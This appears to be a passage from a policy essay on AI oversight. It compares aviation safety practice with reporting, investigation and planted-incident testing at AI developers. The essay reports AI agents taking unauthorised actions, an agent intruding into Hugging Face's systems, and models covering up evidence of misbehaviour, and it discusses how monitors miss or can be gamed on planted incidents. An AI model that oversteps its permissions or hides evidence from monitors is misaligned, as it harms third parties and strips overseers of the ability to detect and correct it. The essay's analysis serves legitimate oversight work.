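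Kaplan also notes that each developer tests on its own code, so their loss figures aren't on the same scale. Loss fell by only 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and models that solve open problems, so switching to slightly easier test code that lowered the loss by 0.02 would look like almost a tenth of that progress. Outsiders would need to hold a common test text that no developer could train on, and run the measurement themselves.

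Kaplan's last and most worrying objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A limit on loss alone could therefore move effort into the stage of training that OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed for their agents' unauthorised actions in 2026.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If leading models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they would, especially once developers had a reason to put all their effort into later training.

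These objections weaken the case for using perplexity as a limit more than the case for using it to trigger review. A record-low perplexity could trigger a new safety case, and so could a large increase in reinforcement learning or a new set of permissions for agents. A developer would then gain little by shifting its effort from lowering perplexity to one of the others.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

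Reviews tied to changes will miss problems that appear only in use, and the people who notice these problems are often employees with no formal part in the review. Confidential reporting in US aviation shows what persuades such people to speak up. The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975 but soon concluded that pilots would report more freely to someone who could not punish them, so NASA took over receiving the reports the next year.

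The FAA may still learn of a pilot's mistake from radar or a controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was not deliberate, and the pilot has no other violation in the past five years. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report a mistake in case the FAA finds out about it. It does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

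Confidentiality deals with other fears, such as embarrassment and trouble with an employer. The scheme loses very little by withholding names, because other pilots can learn that a chart is confusing without knowing who misread it.

Pilots usually report their own mistakes, while engineers at an AI developer are more likely to report a colleague's decision or something a model did. These engineers have no licence to lose, so a regulator's promise not to suspend it would not help them. They need protection from their employer, which can fire them from a well-paid job and may sue them for disclosing confidential information.

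SB 53 gives some of this protection. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Incident reports to the state are confidential whether they come from employees or companies, though legislators and the governor can see them, according to the nonprofit news site CalMatters.

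California's AI law protects whistleblowers only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who keeps the computers running during training may be the first to notice an agent using a forbidden connection but may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but dangerous behaviour by a model may not break any law.

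Lawmakers could easily widen the definition to cover everyone who works for a developer, including contractors. They could also name a technical body to receive reports, as NASA does for aviation, and protect people who give it confidential material in good faith. With these changes, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would at least have known whether the law protected them. Developers could reasonably demand that the technical body protect their secrets as carefully as they do themselves.

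Anonymity will be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could still have written it. If only five engineers saw an alert, their manager can guess who reported it. The company is also easy to identify when there are only about six leading developers.

Companies need a reason to report too. The FAA generally forgoes a fine if an airline promptly discloses a violation, stops it and fixes the cause. California could offer AI developers the same bargain, but its fines reach at most $1 million, so a company with billions in revenue would gain little from avoiding one. Fear of bad publicity probably deters such a company from reporting more than fines do, so a promise of confidentiality would be worth more to it. Victims such as Hugging Face would still have to be free to sue, or the bargain would protect careless developers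 at the victims' expense.

Protected reporting hardly depends on a stable technology, but it does need human witnesses. Every airliner has pilots who notice when something goes wrong, while AI agents at a company may work for days with nobody watching. As agents take over more of the research, there will be fewer people to report what the agents do.

### Investigators who don't need permission

After an incident, outsiders need to find out what happened and why. According to The Decoder, METR thinks they should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

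For this, METR wants investigators to be able to do the following:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
- search the training data to learn how often similar things happened during training
- in the most thorough cases, have parts of the training data removed and see how the behaviour changes.

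Investigators have so far had to negotiate for such access. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to study intrusions by Anthropic's agents, and said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. These terms are generous, but any extension requires mutual agreement, so either side can end the access by declining to extend it.

Negotiated access also affects what the public learns. In October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial motive and perhaps a safety one too, but readers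 still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. A public investigator could at least show the full evidence to a court or a legislative committee in private.

The National Transportation Safety Board can enter an accident site, take charge of the wreckage and demand documents and testimony without having to negotiate. It also names the manufacturer and the airline as parties to the investigation, so their engineers help explain the aircraft, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. AI investigators will need similar help, because the people who trained a model know the most about it. Investigators will also have to watch for staff who steer them towards a convenient explanation.

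The US may create a review board for cybersecurity and AI. In November 2026, amid a series of technology outages, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on a bill from members of both parties to establish one. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents.

Such a bill has to fix two weaknesses of an earlier board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no power to compel evidence and little protection from a change of administration. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under a presidential order. Its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service still called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.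 A board that Congress creates by statute is harder to abolish, and one that can compel evidence does not have to rely on a company's goodwill.

An AI board also needs a trigger that the company does not control. The transportation board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, or delegates the work, so nobody has to persuade it to start. An AI board could be required to open a case whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, and allowed to investigate near misses. A board limited to incidents that meet SB 53's definition would probably have had no authority over the attack on Hugging Face.

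Powers to investigate are useless if the evidence is gone. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not run the main model behind that attack, so a legal right to run it would not have helped. Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the equivalent for AI would be a duty to keep each model version, its logs and its training records for a fixed period. The logs also need protection from the agents. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security, because models are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

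Speed is the remaining difficulty. The transportation board often takes a year or more to publish its final report, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. METR expects a full AI investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests using a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner. Even a late report would be useful if it traced the behaviour to a training method that developers still use.

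### Looking for failures that nobody has reported

Investigators can't start work until someone recognises an incident, and people are bad at spotting things they rarely find. Airport screeners face this problem every day, because hardly any bags contain a bomb. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 by asking volunteers to search pictures of baggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

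Attacks on aircraft are too rare to show how often screeners miss weapons, so airports test screeners with simulated ones. Software adds images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Undercover testers also carry fake weapons through checkpoints. In 2015 the press reported that screeners had missed them in 67 of 70 tests by the Department of Homeland Security.

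An inspector could test an AI developer in the same way. With the agreement of one or two senior people, the inspector would insert a made-up record of an agent breaking its limits into the material that the developer's monitors and staff review. The inspector would then check whether anyone raised the alarm and whether the warning reached someone who could stop the work. The second check is important because OpenAI's staff received an alert in June 2026 and let the hacking test continue.

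If staff catch 18 of 20 planted incidents, the best estimate of their detection rate is 90%, although the true rate could be as low as about 70%. This estimate is rough, but far more informative than an empty incident log. The test also suits an inspector who otherwise knows less than the developer, because only the inspector knows the right answer.

Outsiders have already tested some developers' monitoring at the developers' invitation. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both tests found weaknesses within weeks, which suggests that developers' monitoring has many faults that take fairly little effort to find.

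In an *independent log audit*, an auditor reads a sample of agents' records, including those that no monitor flagged, to look for real incidents that the monitoring missed. A purely random sample is likely to miss rare events. If one session in 10,000 is dangerous, an auditor who reads 1,000 has about a 90% chance of finding none. The auditor should therefore sample more heavily where the risk is highest, such as training runs with internet access or agents that can change security settings, and keep a small random sample in case the danger is elsewhere. The auditor, rather than the developer, should choose the sessions.

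*Surprise exercises* test how a developer responds to an incident. An inspector might announce without warning that an agent has escaped, then measure how long the developer takes to find it, cut off its access and call the right people. Like timing how fast a diesel generator starts, this doesn't require understanding how the model works. The NRC runs a similar test of security at nuclear plants. At least once every three years, it sends a trained team to stage a mock attack on each plant, though the guards know the date in advance.

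Some review, reporting and testing may become routine. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Outside evaluators would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. If those figures included the share of planted incidents that staff caught, outsiders could compare developers without punishing the ones that report the most incidents.

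Active search can also mislead. Inspectors can plant only failures they have thought of, so staff may catch nearly all of them and still miss a new kind. A developer could also train its monitors to recognise the planted cases, which would raise the score without improving anything else. Frequent drills might do harm if staff start to assume that every alarm is another test, so developers would need a firm rule that people treat each alarm as real until a named person tells them otherwise. A monitor that works on one model may fail on the next, so inspectors would have to repeat the tests after every major change.

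When no real incidents occur, though, active search is easier to justify than ordinary inspection. An inspector who finds nothing wrong for five years has trouble defending the budget, as the NRC's cuts show, whereas planted incidents produce a result every time.

| Mechanism | Needs a fixed description? | Needs long experience? | Needs recognisable incidents? | Needs expert inspectors? | Main way it fails |
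|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review triggered by change | Only of what the last review assumed | Some, to set thresholds | No | Yes | Abilities jump between tests |
| Protected reporting | No | No | Yes | Yes, to judge the reports | Witnesses lack protection, or there are none |
| Compelled investigation | No, if the model and records survive | No | Yes, as a trigger | Yes | Findings come too late |
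| Active search | No | No, but tests need repeating | No, except in log audits | Fewer | Real failures differ from planted ones |
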